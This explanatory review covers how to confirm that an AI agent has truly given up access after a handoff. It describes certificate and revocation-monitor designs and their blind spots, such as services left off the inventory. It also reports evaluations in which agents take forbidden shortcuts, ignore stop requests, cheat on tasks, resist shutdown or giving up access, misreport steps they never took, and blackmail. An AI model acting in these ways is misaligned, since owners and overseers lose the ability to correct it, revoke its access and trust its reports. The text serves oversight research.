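Suppose the shopkeeper has changed every password and withheld the real customer list until the agent was gone. The provider running the agent's last task confirms that it has cancelled it, the login server confirms that it has revoked the agent's token, and the agent's process has ended. Zhu and Wang begin with a case in which all three are true, but work the agent started still takes effect.

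The same thing can happen in the shop with two owners. In the morning, the agent uses Owner A's authority to reserve 50 lamps with a supplier and queues a message asking a worker to confirm the purchase. At 12:00 Owner A cancels the task, revokes the token and sees the process end. At 12:05 the worker picks up the message and confirms the reservation, so the shop buys the lamps. The queue had accepted the message before noon, so the purchase no longer depended on the agent's process or token.

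Owner A can't simply shut down the worker, because it also handles refunds for Owner B. The owners need evidence that the lamp purchase can no longer go through, while the refunds continue.

Zhu and Wang call the state they want *root-scoped quiescence*. A root is the original source of an authority, here Owner A. The authority is quiescent when no service will accept another action under it and every action accepted earlier is accounted for. "Root-scoped" means that the claim covers only this withdrawn authority, so the worker can still be acting for Owner B. A quiescence certificate is signed evidence that an authority has reached this state within a stated inventory.

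### The procedure

The procedure gives each owner's authority a version number. If Owner A's authority is at version 7, every job, credential and message created under it includes that number.

1. At 12:00, Owner A enters the withdrawal in a ledger that survives crashes. The same entry retires version 7, fixes the inventory of services to check, and fixes the list of messages that those services have sent each other under version 7. Nobody can issue or extend authority under version 7 from then on.
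2. Each service starts refusing new actions under version 7. The supplier might do so at 12:02 and the payment company at 12:04. Zhu and Wang call this barrier a fence.
3. Each service accounts for the version 7 actions that it accepted before its fence went up. It signs a receipt for each, stating what the action was and which authority it used.
4. The services match every message on the list with a receipt, which shows that the receiving service accepted the message, refused it or let it expire.
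5. A verifier combines the services' signed reports, after checking that they all concern the same withdrawal and the same inventory.

The withdrawal at 12:00 doesn't reach the supplier until 12:02, and the procedure allows for this. If the worker confirms the lamps at 12:01, the purchase stands and the supplier signs a receipt for it. If the worker tries to confirm them at 12:05, the supplier refuses. The supplier decides which case applies from the order of events in its own log. This avoids comparing its clock with the payment company's, since clocks on different computers rarely agree exactly.

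In symbols, let *F*(*p*) be the point in service *p*'s log at which its fence went up. For every action *k* that *p* accepts under the withdrawn authority, *k* must come before *F*(*p*), and *p* must have signed a receipt for it. Let *T* be the list of messages fixed at 12:00, *S* the messages that the services' reports show as sent, and *R* the messages with a valid receipt. The verifier then requires

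*S* = *T* = *R*

This compares the messages one by one because, if the verifier compared only totals, one lost message and one duplicate would cancel out.

A job that began under Owner A's authority can continue under Owner B's only if the system explicitly switches it over, B's authority is current and sufficient by itself, and the job stays exactly the same. It isn't enough for the worker to also have a grant from B. In the example, B authorized the worker only to handle refunds, so the system can't switch the lamp purchase to B's authority.

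### Why empty queues don't add up to a closed system

Some of the agent's work can remain even when every service correctly reports that it has none, so querying each service is not enough.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:05:00 | The order system sends a message to the email service |
| 12:05:01 | The order system checks its queue and reports that it is empty |
| 12:05:02 | The email service checks its queue and reports that it is empty |
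| 12:05:03 | The message arrives at the email service |

The two reports would be the same if the email service were going to refuse the message, so they can't show whether an email will go out. The verifier can find out by matching sent messages with receipts. The order system has a record of sending the message, so the verifier won't issue a certificate until the email service provides a receipt. If the receipt shows that the email service accepted the message, the service's report must also include the job that the message started.

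Computer scientists have long faced the similar problem of determining when a calculation spread over many machines has finished. Zhu and Wang borrow from methods that go back to 1980, but they check for remaining authority rather than activity. The worker can still be running for Owner B after Owner A's authority is quiescent. Owner A's authority can also remain when every program is idle at midnight, because the nightly job is waiting to run at 02:00.

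### The three verdicts

| Verdict | What the verifier has | Example from the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Quiescent | Complete, consistent reports that account for everything | Every service has a fence, and the supplier has refused the worker's message |
| Not quiescent | Proof that something specific is still open | The nightly job is still scheduled under version 7 |
| Indeterminate | Missing, outdated or conflicting evidence, but no specific problem | The payment company hasn't sent a report |

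If the nightly job is still scheduled, the verdict is "not quiescent" even if the payment company hasn't reported, because the job is something definite for the owner to fix.

Suppose every other service is closed and the payment company still hasn't reported by 18:00. It may have no work left from the agent, or it may have a delayed callback that will issue a refund at midnight. The shopkeeper can't tell which from the silence, so treating silence as success would sometimes mean certifying a system that is still open.

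Zhu and Wang prove that if a service offers neither a complete list of its work nor a way to block it, any verifier that never certifies an open system must also fail to certify some closed ones. They accept this limitation, so a service that stays out of reach forever can prevent certification forever. The owner may cut the service off or take the matter to its managers, but may not relabel the verdict as success.

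An enforced expiry can be evidence that access has ended, but a timeout alone is not. If the supplier cancels any unconfirmed reservation at 18:00, and the verifier has a trustworthy clock, then the passing of 18:00 is evidence that the reservation can't become a purchase. If the shopkeeper merely stops waiting at 18:00, the reservation is unchanged at the supplier and could still become a purchase.

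"I don't know" is also a useful answer for the shop. The shopkeeper might reasonably open without the payment company's report, but would know to watch the payment account.

### What the certificate assumes

Zhu and Wang prove that the procedure never issues a false certificate if nine assumptions hold. Two more are needed to guarantee that a certificate eventually arrives. In plain words, the most important are these:

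- The inventory covers every service that the withdrawn authority could reach, and every route by which those services pass work to each other.
- Each service reports truthfully and leaves nothing out.
- Every action that matters passes through a point where a service can refuse it.
- Every job, credential and message has carried a record of its authority since it was created.

The ledger must also survive crashes, and signatures must be impossible to forge. But a genuine signature shows only who made a report, so a service can still mislead the verifier by signing a false report.

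Zhu and Wang do not assume that the agent is honest. They suppose that it may start helpers just before the shutdown, reuse old credentials, or try to pass off Owner A's work as Owner B's. If their assumptions hold, these tricks can delay a certificate but can't produce a false one. This is much better than asking the agent whether it has finished, because the shopkeeper doesn't have to take its word.

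The demands on the services are hard to meet because a service can report accurately on the wrong event. *When Does Authorization End?* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) examined what four widely used systems can accurately report about work they have already authorized. In the test of Kafka, which passes records between programs, an administrator deleted a permission and every server in the group applied the deletion, but a request that a server had approved earlier could still add a record. The servers had stopped approving new requests, but they could have stopped the old one at a later point, after approving it.

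Santos-Grueiro calls that last point the effect frontier. In NATS, another messaging system, a program that has taken a message from the queue can still be working on it, and can publish a result, after the queue is empty. An owner who relied on the empty queue would be checking too early a point on the path.

Santos-Grueiro built a gate for Kafka that blocks new uses of a withdrawn permission and reports the withdrawal complete only after earlier requests have finished. In a test deployment, this closed the gap for one common kind of write without delaying unrelated requests. So a service can sometimes provide the evidence a certificate needs, but its software may need changes first.

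### The tests

Zhu and Wang tested a working version of the procedure on 17 cases, and all of them produced the correct outcomes registered beforehand. In seven of the cases, a worker program had already scheduled an action when the shutdown began.

| What happened after the worker scheduled the action | Cases | Late action |
|---|---|---|
| The worker acknowledged a cancellation | 2 | Accepted |
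| The ledger also recorded a withdrawal, but no fence went up | 1 | Accepted |
| The ledger recorded a withdrawal and a fence went up | 2 | Refused |
| The same, followed by a restart | 1 | Refused |
| The same, with a program that had opened the ledger before the withdrawal | 1 | Refused |

The action was scheduled and the cancellation acknowledged in the same order each time, so the comparison shows that the fence caused the difference in outcome. Recording a withdrawal without fences would leave the shop open to anything the agent had already started or scheduled.

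The other ten cases tested the bookkeeping. In two of them, a service gave too little evidence, and the verdict was "indeterminate". In two more, a job or a message was still open, and the verdict was "not quiescent". One case moved a job from Owner A's authority to Owner B's. Another confirmed that a job needing both authorities could not proceed with only one.

Zhu and Wang also wrote a separate program to check the records. It shares no code with the main program, and its results matched in all 17 cases. They then altered the records in 44 ways, for example by moving the sending of a message to after the withdrawal. Each time, they recalculated the digital fingerprints that would otherwise have revealed the change, so the checker could detect it only from inconsistencies in the events themselves. It rejected all 44 altered versions.

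These results are good evidence that the software follows its own rules, but much weaker evidence that it would work for a shop, because the tests used no real providers. The worker was a real program, but the "services" were entries in a local file, and the actions were harmless records. The same researchers also wrote the procedure, the cases and the checker, so all three could contain the same mistaken assumption about how services behave.

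### Two other definitions of completion

Liu and colleagues' gateway experiment showed how a revocation can be delivered but fail to take effect. They count a revocation as complete only after it passes the last two of their six stages, in which every listed gateway confirms that it refuses the revoked access and no forbidden effect follows for a fixed period. They check for effects separately by inspecting the files and database rows directly, while Zhu and Wang rely on the services' reports.

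The monitoring program has four possible verdicts: "complete within the stated limits", "partly enforced", "indeterminate" and "violated". A verdict of "violated" is permanent. If a gateway lets a request through at 12:10 and confirms at 12:15 that it has stopped doing so, the verdict stays "violated".

Liu and colleagues compared the full monitor with two simpler rules on eight test cases, only one of which was a completed revocation. A rule that counted the revocation as complete once the receivers had stored it was wrong in the other seven. A rule that waited for every gateway to confirm was wrong in five. In three of those, a gateway had admitted a request or an effect had occurred. In the other two, the observation period hadn't ended or evidence about effects was missing. The full monitor made no mistakes, but the researchers had designed the cases to test it and made this comparison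 afterward, so the result is weak evidence of how often each rule would fail in practice.

The monitor passed all 14 planned tests, which included restarts and attempts to change the evidence. It gave a verdict for 1,024 gateways in under a hundredth of a second, but saving all their confirmations took almost four seconds.

In a test with a working agent, the revocation reached the gateways in 20 runs, and the monitor reported completion in 17. In the other three, the agent stopped by itself before making another request, and the monitor gave no verdict. That seems right, because without another request there was no evidence that the gateways would refuse one.

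The fixed observation period is a weakness for a handoff. If it ended at 18:00, the monitor could report completion eight hours before the nightly job ran at 02:00. Zhu and Wang's fence has no end time, so it would still reject the job if the job used version 7.

Moon Lee's technical note *From Revocation to Closure* (2026) is about checking evidence that someone else collected. According to Zhu and Wang, it sorts the evidence into four kinds: the agent's authority, its running work, its commitments, and the state of the systems it operated. Completion means the evidence satisfies a specification the owner declared beforehand. Lee's method doesn't stop anything itself. Zhu and Wang see the two methods as complementary, since their procedure produces evidence that a checker like Lee's could examine. They report no test results for it.

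| Work | What counts as completion | Evidence | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and Wang | No service will accept another action under one withdrawn authority, and earlier actions are accounted for | Signed reports from every service, and a receipt for every message | 17 of 17 cases as expected; 44 of 44 altered records rejected |
| Liu and colleagues | Every listed gateway refuses the agent, and no forbidden effect occurs in a fixed period | Confirmations from gateways, and separate checks of files and databases | 14 of 14 tests passed; no mistakes in the eight-case comparison |
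| Lee | The evidence satisfies a declared specification | Evidence that others submit | None given by Zhu and Wang |
| Santos-Grueiro | No new permission can be issued, and none already issued can lead to an effect the owner's rules reject | A model of one service's behavior, based on documents and tests | Gaps found in real systems; one closed in a Kafka test deployment |

Santos-Grueiro's definition is the most permissive about work still running. For example, it lets a refund continue if the money can only go to the right customer in the right amount, because no possible outcome would break the owner's rules.

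### What a correct certificate leaves out

None of these methods reverses an effect that has already happened. If the worker bought the lamps at 12:01, the shop still owns all 50 even if a certificate issued at 12:30 is correct. Returning them is a separate job that needs its own authority. Zhu and Wang also exclude physical consequences, so a parcel that left the warehouse at 11:55 would still be in transit.

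They exclude information that the agent has already seen, too, including any copies it kept.

Certifying one authority at a time leaves a less obvious gap. Suppose the nightly job sends a second copy of the orders to an address the agent chose. The shopkeeper needs the backup, so they move the job to the shop's own authority. The procedure checks that the new authority covers the job and that the job hasn't changed. Unless the shop's rules forbid sending orders to outside addresses, the job will keep sending the second copy after the move. The certificate would correctly show that the agent's old authority had ended, but the agent would still receive the orders every night.

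A backdoor in the shop's code could be missed in the same way if the code runs under the shopkeeper's authority. Quiescence is therefore narrower than relinquishment. It covers what the agent could do with its withdrawn permission, including through jobs and helpers that still use it, but not what may now be done for the agent under other people's permissions.

### Is the inventory the hard part?

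One objection is that these methods assume the hardest step, compiling a complete inventory, is already done. If the shopkeeper had such an inventory, closing everything on it would be laborious but fairly straightforward. The cases in earlier sections went wrong mostly because a list was missing something, such as the four credentials that Cloudflare thought were unused, or the model version that OpenAI found running six days after it believed it had shut down every version.

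Surveys also suggest that few companies have such a list. *Agent Decommissioning and Retirement* (2026) cites a Cloud Security Alliance survey in which 82% of enterprises had unknown AI agents running on their systems. The figure is hard to interpret, since a company can presumably report only the unknown agents it later discovered, but it fits Arrakis's finding that many idle agents have no owner.

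Zhu and Wang partly answer this with an inventory that has to list services and the connections between them. Each service then lists its own jobs, credentials and messages, so jobs that the agent starts at the last minute don't have to be on the inventory if they run on a listed service. The shopkeeper might need to name only six services, rather than every key the agent ever made.

They also make known gaps visible. If the shopkeeper lists a parcel company that can't say what work it has accepted, the verdict is "indeterminate", and nobody can quietly drop the company from the inventory to get a better verdict. The certificate names the exact version of the inventory it covers. If the shopkeeper discovers a seventh service next week, the old certificate doesn't cover it, and the procedure has to start again with a new withdrawal and new evidence.

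This reply works only for known gaps. Suppose the agent opened an account with a second parcel company and nobody recorded it. If all six listed services send complete reports and every message has a receipt, the verdict is "quiescent", even though the agent can still send parcels at the shop's expense. This happens because the procedure has no step that looks for missing services. Zhu and Wang exclude such routes from their proof and leave them to a separate audit of the inventory.

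Liu and colleagues limit their claim in the same way. Their verdict applies only to the gateways, requests and period registered in advance, and they state that it can't rule out an unknown gateway.

Santos-Grueiro's work on Kafka suggests that such gaps arise easily, even when an expert studies a single program with public source code. The first version of the Kafka model allowed the system to report completion once every server had applied the deletion. Santos-Grueiro found that this missed a case by pausing an approved request and watching it take effect later. Computer-checked proofs support the method, but they apply only to the paths in the model. Santos-Grueiro acknowledges that the checks can show that a model is incomplete but not that it is complete.

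I think the objection is right about where the difficulty lies, but the methods are still useful. A shopkeeper with a complete inventory and no certificate could still end up with 50 lamps. The methods solve that problem, and they narrow the vague question of whether the agent is gone to whether the list of services is complete.

That narrower question is easier to answer if the owner plans for it before the agent starts work. Zhu and Wang assume that all new authority passes through a single recorded point. If the agent could open accounts only through such a point, the record would list every service it had joined. The shop's agent worked without one, and its jobs and messages carry no record of whose authority they used. If the shopkeeper applied the procedure now, the verdict would be "indeterminate".

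## What do agent evaluations test, and what do they miss?

A shopkeeper who can't get a certificate may at least want to know whether agents tend to give up access when asked. Most of the evidence comes from evaluations, in which researchers put agents in test situations and score their behavior.

An evaluation can measure capability, which is what an agent can do, or propensity, which is what it tends to do when it has a choice. RepliBench, from 2025, measured capability by testing whether agents could manage the steps of copying themselves to other computers. Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko accept in *Instrumental Choices* that such tests show agents can acquire resources and keep themselves running when someone prompts or equips them to. But the tests don't show whether an agent would choose to do this against its instructions.

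System cards, the safety reports that developers publish with new models, still include capability tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), for example, assesses capabilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. An agent that built a shop was clearly able to keep a key to it, so the shopkeeper mainly needs to know about its propensity to do so.

### Taking forbidden shortcuts

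Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues gave agents seven office tasks, each with an approved method and a shortcut that the rules usually forbid. In one task, a team's cloud service is about to run out of credit. The agent can scale the service down and request an extension, or it can take credits from another team without the finance department's approval. In other tasks, the shortcut is to use an account the agent wasn't assigned, or to interfere with the controls that will shut down its machine.

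Ten models attempted every task three times under each of eight conditions, for 1,680 runs in all. They took the shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1%. Gemini 3 Flash took it in 17.3% of its runs and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 16.7%. The other eight models together took it in 2.2% of theirs, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, which never took it.

The rate rose most, by 15.7 percentage points, when the researchers blocked the approved method of finishing the task. Telling the agent that success was critical had no comparable effect. In a small follow-up that blocked the approved method again, the two Gemini models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs. Adding an approved way to report being stuck reduced this to 4 of 18, and a reminder of the policy worked equally well.

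This suggests that unfinished work makes a handoff riskier. If the shop's agent has to leave before repairing the discount form, it may be more likely to keep a key for later. Giving it a place to report the unfinished repair would probably help.

One of the seven tasks resembles a handoff. The agent resolves customer support tickets and should pass information to the next shift through an approved queue. The forbidden shortcut is to leave hidden notes for future sessions. Three other tasks account for 73 of the 86 shortcuts, so agents left hidden notes in at most 13 of this task's 240 runs.

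### Ignoring a request to stop

In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents stop partway through a job when asked. They took records of agents doing programming tasks, inserted a request to stop, and gave each record to a model to continue. The model could stop, postpone, refuse, or ask to have the request's digital signature checked to confirm it came from the real operator.

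Seven models took 63,000 of these tests. They failed to comply in 0.8% of tests based on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, and in 3.6% of those based on Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks. The rate was 1.4% in tests based on records of real developers' sessions. Qwen 3.8 27B had the highest failure rate, 11.7% on Terminal-Bench 2. GPT-5.6-Sol and Claude Fable 5 stayed at or below 0.3% throughout.

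In 60.8% of the failures in the developers' sessions, the agent carried on even after confirming that the request was genuine. A common explanation was that the task came first, and some agents wanted to finish or submit work that was nearly done. But the scoring exaggerates the resistance a little, because in 18.5% of the failures in these sessions for which the researchers recorded a reason, the agent agreed to stop but chose the "postpone" option.

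On Terminal-Bench, Fable 5 ignored no stop requests when it could check their signatures and 23.0% when it couldn't. Qwen's rate rose to 47.5% without the check. Biyani and colleagues also planted 32 false stop requests in files that the agents read, where the right response was to continue. Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped for 26 of them and Fable 5 for one.

The shopkeeper wouldn't want an agent that hands the shop's keys to anyone who asks. A useful test of handoffs would therefore need false requests as well as genuine ones. Otherwise, an agent that grants every request might get the best score.

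Results from one test may not carry over to another. Gemini 3.1 Pro took forbidden shortcuts at the second-highest rate among the ten models that Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues tested, but it ignored at most 1.1% of genuine stop requests in each of the three settings that Biyani and colleagues used.

### Cheating

Several evaluations measure reward hacking, or getting credit for a task without doing it properly. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026 by the security startup Gray Swan, includes a reward-hacking test with 25 scenarios based on ordinary tasks and results for 20 models. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. A Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), gives rates of 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

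*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a scenario in which an agent had to free up space in shared storage. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting the deletion. An agent cleaning up during a handoff could be just as careless.

In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute reported on five models it had tested on hacking challenges. According to *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026), all five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked. *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026) reports that GPT-5.4 tried to cheat most often, in 67 of 475 attempts (14.1%), and Claude Mythos Preview least often, in 7.8%.

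Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, cautions against describing such behavior as an AI "going rogue". "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," she told Scientific American. That is a good reason not to assume that an agent building a shop would cheat as often. A low cheating rate is still mildly reassuring to a new owner, because an agent that fakes its test results might also fake its clean-up.

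### Giving up access

*SurvAIval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing a handoff. In its 142 scenarios, a simulated human leaves an agent to make a decision about itself, such as whether to accept shutdown, hand its work to a replacement, or give up access or computing power. Any attempt to prevent, delay or reverse the outcome the human needs counts as self-preservation, whatever the agent's reason.

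Agents showed self-preservation in 26.4% of 6,944 episodes across 15 models. In 70% of those cases, the outcome the human needed never happened. The self-preservation rate ranged from 4% for Gemini 4 Argon to 64% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Of the nine kinds of decision, giving up access or computing power produced the most self-preservation, at 69% of episodes. All 15 models showed it. This is a worrying result for new owners, but it doesn't mean that 69% of agents would keep a key to the shop:

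- The scenarios behind the 69% combine eight pressures that might encourage resistance. Typically, the agent faces permanent deletion and nobody will review what it does.
- The nine kinds of decision share 46 scenarios, or about five each, so one unusual scenario could change the figure a lot.
- The count includes hesitating before complying, and handing the decision back to the human. Claude Haiku 5.5 had an overall rate of 61%, but in 43% of those cases it handed the decision back. The shopkeeper might be glad that the agent had asked.

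A reviewer who read only the conversation would have missed many of the failures. In 35% of the self-preservation cases, the agent promised to take the necessary step but never did, and in another 9% it claimed to have taken a step that it hadn't. Zhang and colleagues cite ROGUE, a June 2026 evaluation of whether computer-using agents accept correction, as part of the evidence that text-only tests can miss failures that appear only when agents act.

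Zhang and colleagues asked a coding agent to uninstall itself and delete its memory. The agent resisted in 10% of episodes, but in 54% when the memory also held a free clinic's notes that existed nowhere else. The agent only needed to tell the human about the notes, and the researchers counted keeping or copying the memory as self-preservation. An agent might therefore keep the shop's customer list because the shopkeeper may have no backup. The shopkeeper could remove that reason by saving the list somewhere else before asking the agent to delete it.

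Agents can also resist the shutdown of related agents, such as ones they started. When agents showed self-preservation after a request for such a shutdown, they intervened directly in 70% of cases. Fortune (2026) reported on an earlier paper in which all seven models tested tried to protect another model from shutdown.

### Four questions about a handoff

To show that an agent had given up access, an evaluation would have to include a request to give it up and a later check for anything the agent had kept. The table compares the three evaluations that involve shutdown, continuity or access.

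| Evaluation | Does anyone tell the agent to hand over? | Do the researchers inspect the environment after it says it has finished? | Do they keep watching for a period afterward? | Do they check whether a later run, or another copy of the model, uses what it left? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues | Not its access, though one task has an approved queue for passing on information | Yes, they check files, settings and records | No | No, although one task checks for hidden notes |
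| Biyani and colleagues | No, only to stop | No, they score its response to the request | No | No |
| Zhang and colleagues | In some scenarios, but the human leaves the decision to the agent | Partly, they check a log of its actions in a simulated environment | No, an episode has at most 20 turns | No |

None of the three tests the last two questions. Suppose the shop's agent deleted its administrator account in front of the researchers but had already given a key to a helper. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues' method might find the key if they thought to look for it. None of the three would show whether the helper used it a week later.

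The last column matters because an agent can leave something that only others will use, as the agents in the July 2026 incident did with a stolen signing key. Researchers can test how what one agent leaves behind affects others. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents that could see a shared record of their teammates' work. Of the agents that saw a cheat labeled as accepted, 94% cheated too. Most agents still copied the cheat when it was labeled as rejected. When agents that had seen an accepted cheat moved to a new problem with an empty record, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of agents that had previously seen an empty record.

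Vaid tested the spread of cheating rather than access, but the results suggest that marking a leftover key as forbidden would be a poor substitute for revoking it. The PORTICO tests checked whether an agent could reuse old access after a subtask, but no one had taken over from the agent.

### Why the tests end early

Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues run each test in a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment that starts with the same files each time. Researchers usually delete a sandbox after the run so that one agent's actions can't affect the next, which keeps the runs comparable. But deleting the sandbox also destroys any key or scheduled job the agent left there, so nobody can check whether it would have worked later.

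The other two evaluations leave even less to check afterward. Biyani and colleagues' tests, which are based on the two benchmarks, don't run the agent's commands. In Zhang and colleagues' scenarios, a language model makes up the result of every action, so there is no real account to try logging in to the next day.

Most evaluations also stop scoring when the task ends. That makes sense if the researchers want to know whether the agent completed the task or broke a rule during it, and it keeps testing cheap. Repeating all 1,680 of Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues' runs would cost about $300, but keeping that many environments running for a month and checking them would cost far more.

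Short tests also cover sudden crises better than slow preparation. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) notes that neither of two earlier studies of self-preservation tested subtle forms, such as hiding an ability or acting well in advance to prevent a shutdown. Biyani and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit in their tests, which would give a perfect score to an agent that manipulated its operator into never asking it to stop.

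### Does the agent know that it is in a test?

A model that recognizes a test might behave better than it would at work. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in 55.1% of the runs where it stated that the situation was real, but in 6.5% of those where it stated that the situation was a test. Other features of the runs could explain some of this difference, because the model itself judged whether the situation was real.

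Newer results are less clear. Zhang and colleagues had the written reasoning of three models. Two of them, Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-27B, called the episode a probable test in 95% and 98% of cases, yet still showed self-preservation in 29% and 48% of episodes. Telling agents that they were in an evaluation reduced self-preservation only from 68% to 60%. The researchers conclude that recognizing the test is unlikely to be the main cause of the behavior. However, these results don't show how the models would behave if they were sure that nobody was testing them.

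Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found only 11 clear mentions of a test in their 1,680 runs. The agent kept to the rules in ten of these and took the shortcut in the other, despite suspecting a test. The researchers couldn't read reasoning that the developers had encrypted, and a model can presumably recognize a test without mentioning it.

One remedy is to make tests harder to tell from real work. Biyani and colleagues had two other models estimate how likely each record was to come from an evaluation. With the stop request included, the average estimate was 0.95 for SWE-bench, 0.98 for Terminal-Bench, and 0.79 for tests based on the developers' real sessions. Records of real use scored 0.81, so by this measure the session-based tests were about as lifelike as real use. However, the agents under test might have detected clues that the two models missed.

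An agent's ability to recognize a test would probably matter more in a test of handoffs. An agent that planned to return a month later could behave perfectly while the researchers watched, whether or not it knew it was being tested. To tell it from an honest agent, the researchers would have to find the access it had kept or wait for it to come back.

### Public descriptions of recovery

If tests can't rule out leftover access, the owner may need to undo whatever an agent does with it. In *When Agents Act Unwatched*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) reviewed 63 public documents about agentic systems to see how well they describe safeguards, including ways to undo an agent's actions. Of these documents, 46 were research papers and the rest were mostly technical documentation, engineering notes and governance frameworks.

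The documents described what agents do much more clearly than how to correct it. Shi and DiFranzo found a clear account of the agent's tools in 40 and of monitoring or activity records in 37. Only 2 clearly described recovery or rollback, meaning a way to undo, pause or repair an effect on the outside world, and another 38 described it partially. Retrying a task didn't count as recovery, since resending a mistaken email, for example, doesn't retract the first one.

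Shi and DiFranzo warn that this doesn't measure how many systems have such controls. A company may have a good recovery procedure that it doesn't publish, and a research paper may leave recovery out because it is about something else. Shi and DiFranzo also chose the documents for their detail rather than at random, and one person did most of the classification. Still, the review suggests that a shopkeeper comparing agents could easily learn which tools each one uses, but would often struggle to find out how to reverse a bad change.

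### Do access controls make the agent's disposition irrelevant?

Developers have written down how they want their models to behave. In its constitution, which describes the intended character of its Claude models, Anthropic asks them not to undermine people's ability to correct, retrain or shut them down. OpenAI reorganized its equivalent, the Model Spec, in October 2026. The Spec makes faithfulness to human intent the foundation of a model's behavior, within limits set by OpenAI and subject to human oversight.

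A written norm doesn't guarantee that a model will follow it. Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 come from the same developer, but in Zhang and colleagues' tests, Haiku had one of the highest rates of self-preservation and Opus had one of the lowest.

One response is to stop relying on the agent's disposition. If every service rejects the agent's credentials, the agent can't use them to return even if it wants to. Zhu and Wang designed their certificate for this case, and their proof holds even if the agent is dishonest. Controls also guard against carelessness by well-intentioned agents. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) describes offline reconstructions of reported incidents, in which agents built on five current models repeated the original mistake in 18% to 33% of runs. Most of the incidents that had caused real harm involved no attacker. They happened because an agent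 overlooked an ordinary hazard while doing its task. The paper recommends keeping credentials for live systems out of agents' reach.

A supporter of this view can add that disposition is hard to measure, as Gemini 3.1 Pro's mixed results show. Shi and DiFranzo also point out that a model may do well on a benchmark even if the software around it grants far too much access.

The opposing view is that controls can't close a route missing from the inventory, and no owner can be sure the inventory is complete. An agent willing to give up access would report such a route, or at least not use it. The Center for AI Safety's *ML Safety Newsletter 15* describes willingness to accept correction and shutdown as "an extra layer of security" around agents whose goals may be wrong. On this view, developers should train and test for that willingness even if owners also use strict controls.

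The first view is right about known routes, because once the payment company rejects the old key, it doesn't matter what the agent would have done with it. The second view is right about unknown routes, but it is less useful to the owner than it seems, because a willing agent can forget a route and the owner can't easily tell a willing agent from one that is pretending.

Suppose, as a rough illustration, that 5% of agents would deliberately keep a route and that the owner's checks miss one route in ten. If these were independent, 0.5% of handoffs would leave a route that the agent had kept on purpose. But an agent that wants to keep a route will probably also try to hide it, so the checks would miss more than one in ten of these, and the true figure would be between 0.5% and 5%. Better controls and an agent more willing to give up access would each reduce it.

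Owners can also make the handoff depend less on the agent. In most of Zhang and colleagues' scenarios, the agent had to carry out the unwelcome step itself. When the researchers changed 12 of these so that the step would happen unless the agent interfered, agents objected slightly more often but blocked the outcome in about 16% of episodes, down from 24%. For the shop, this favors a key that expires on the day of the handoff over one the agent has to delete.
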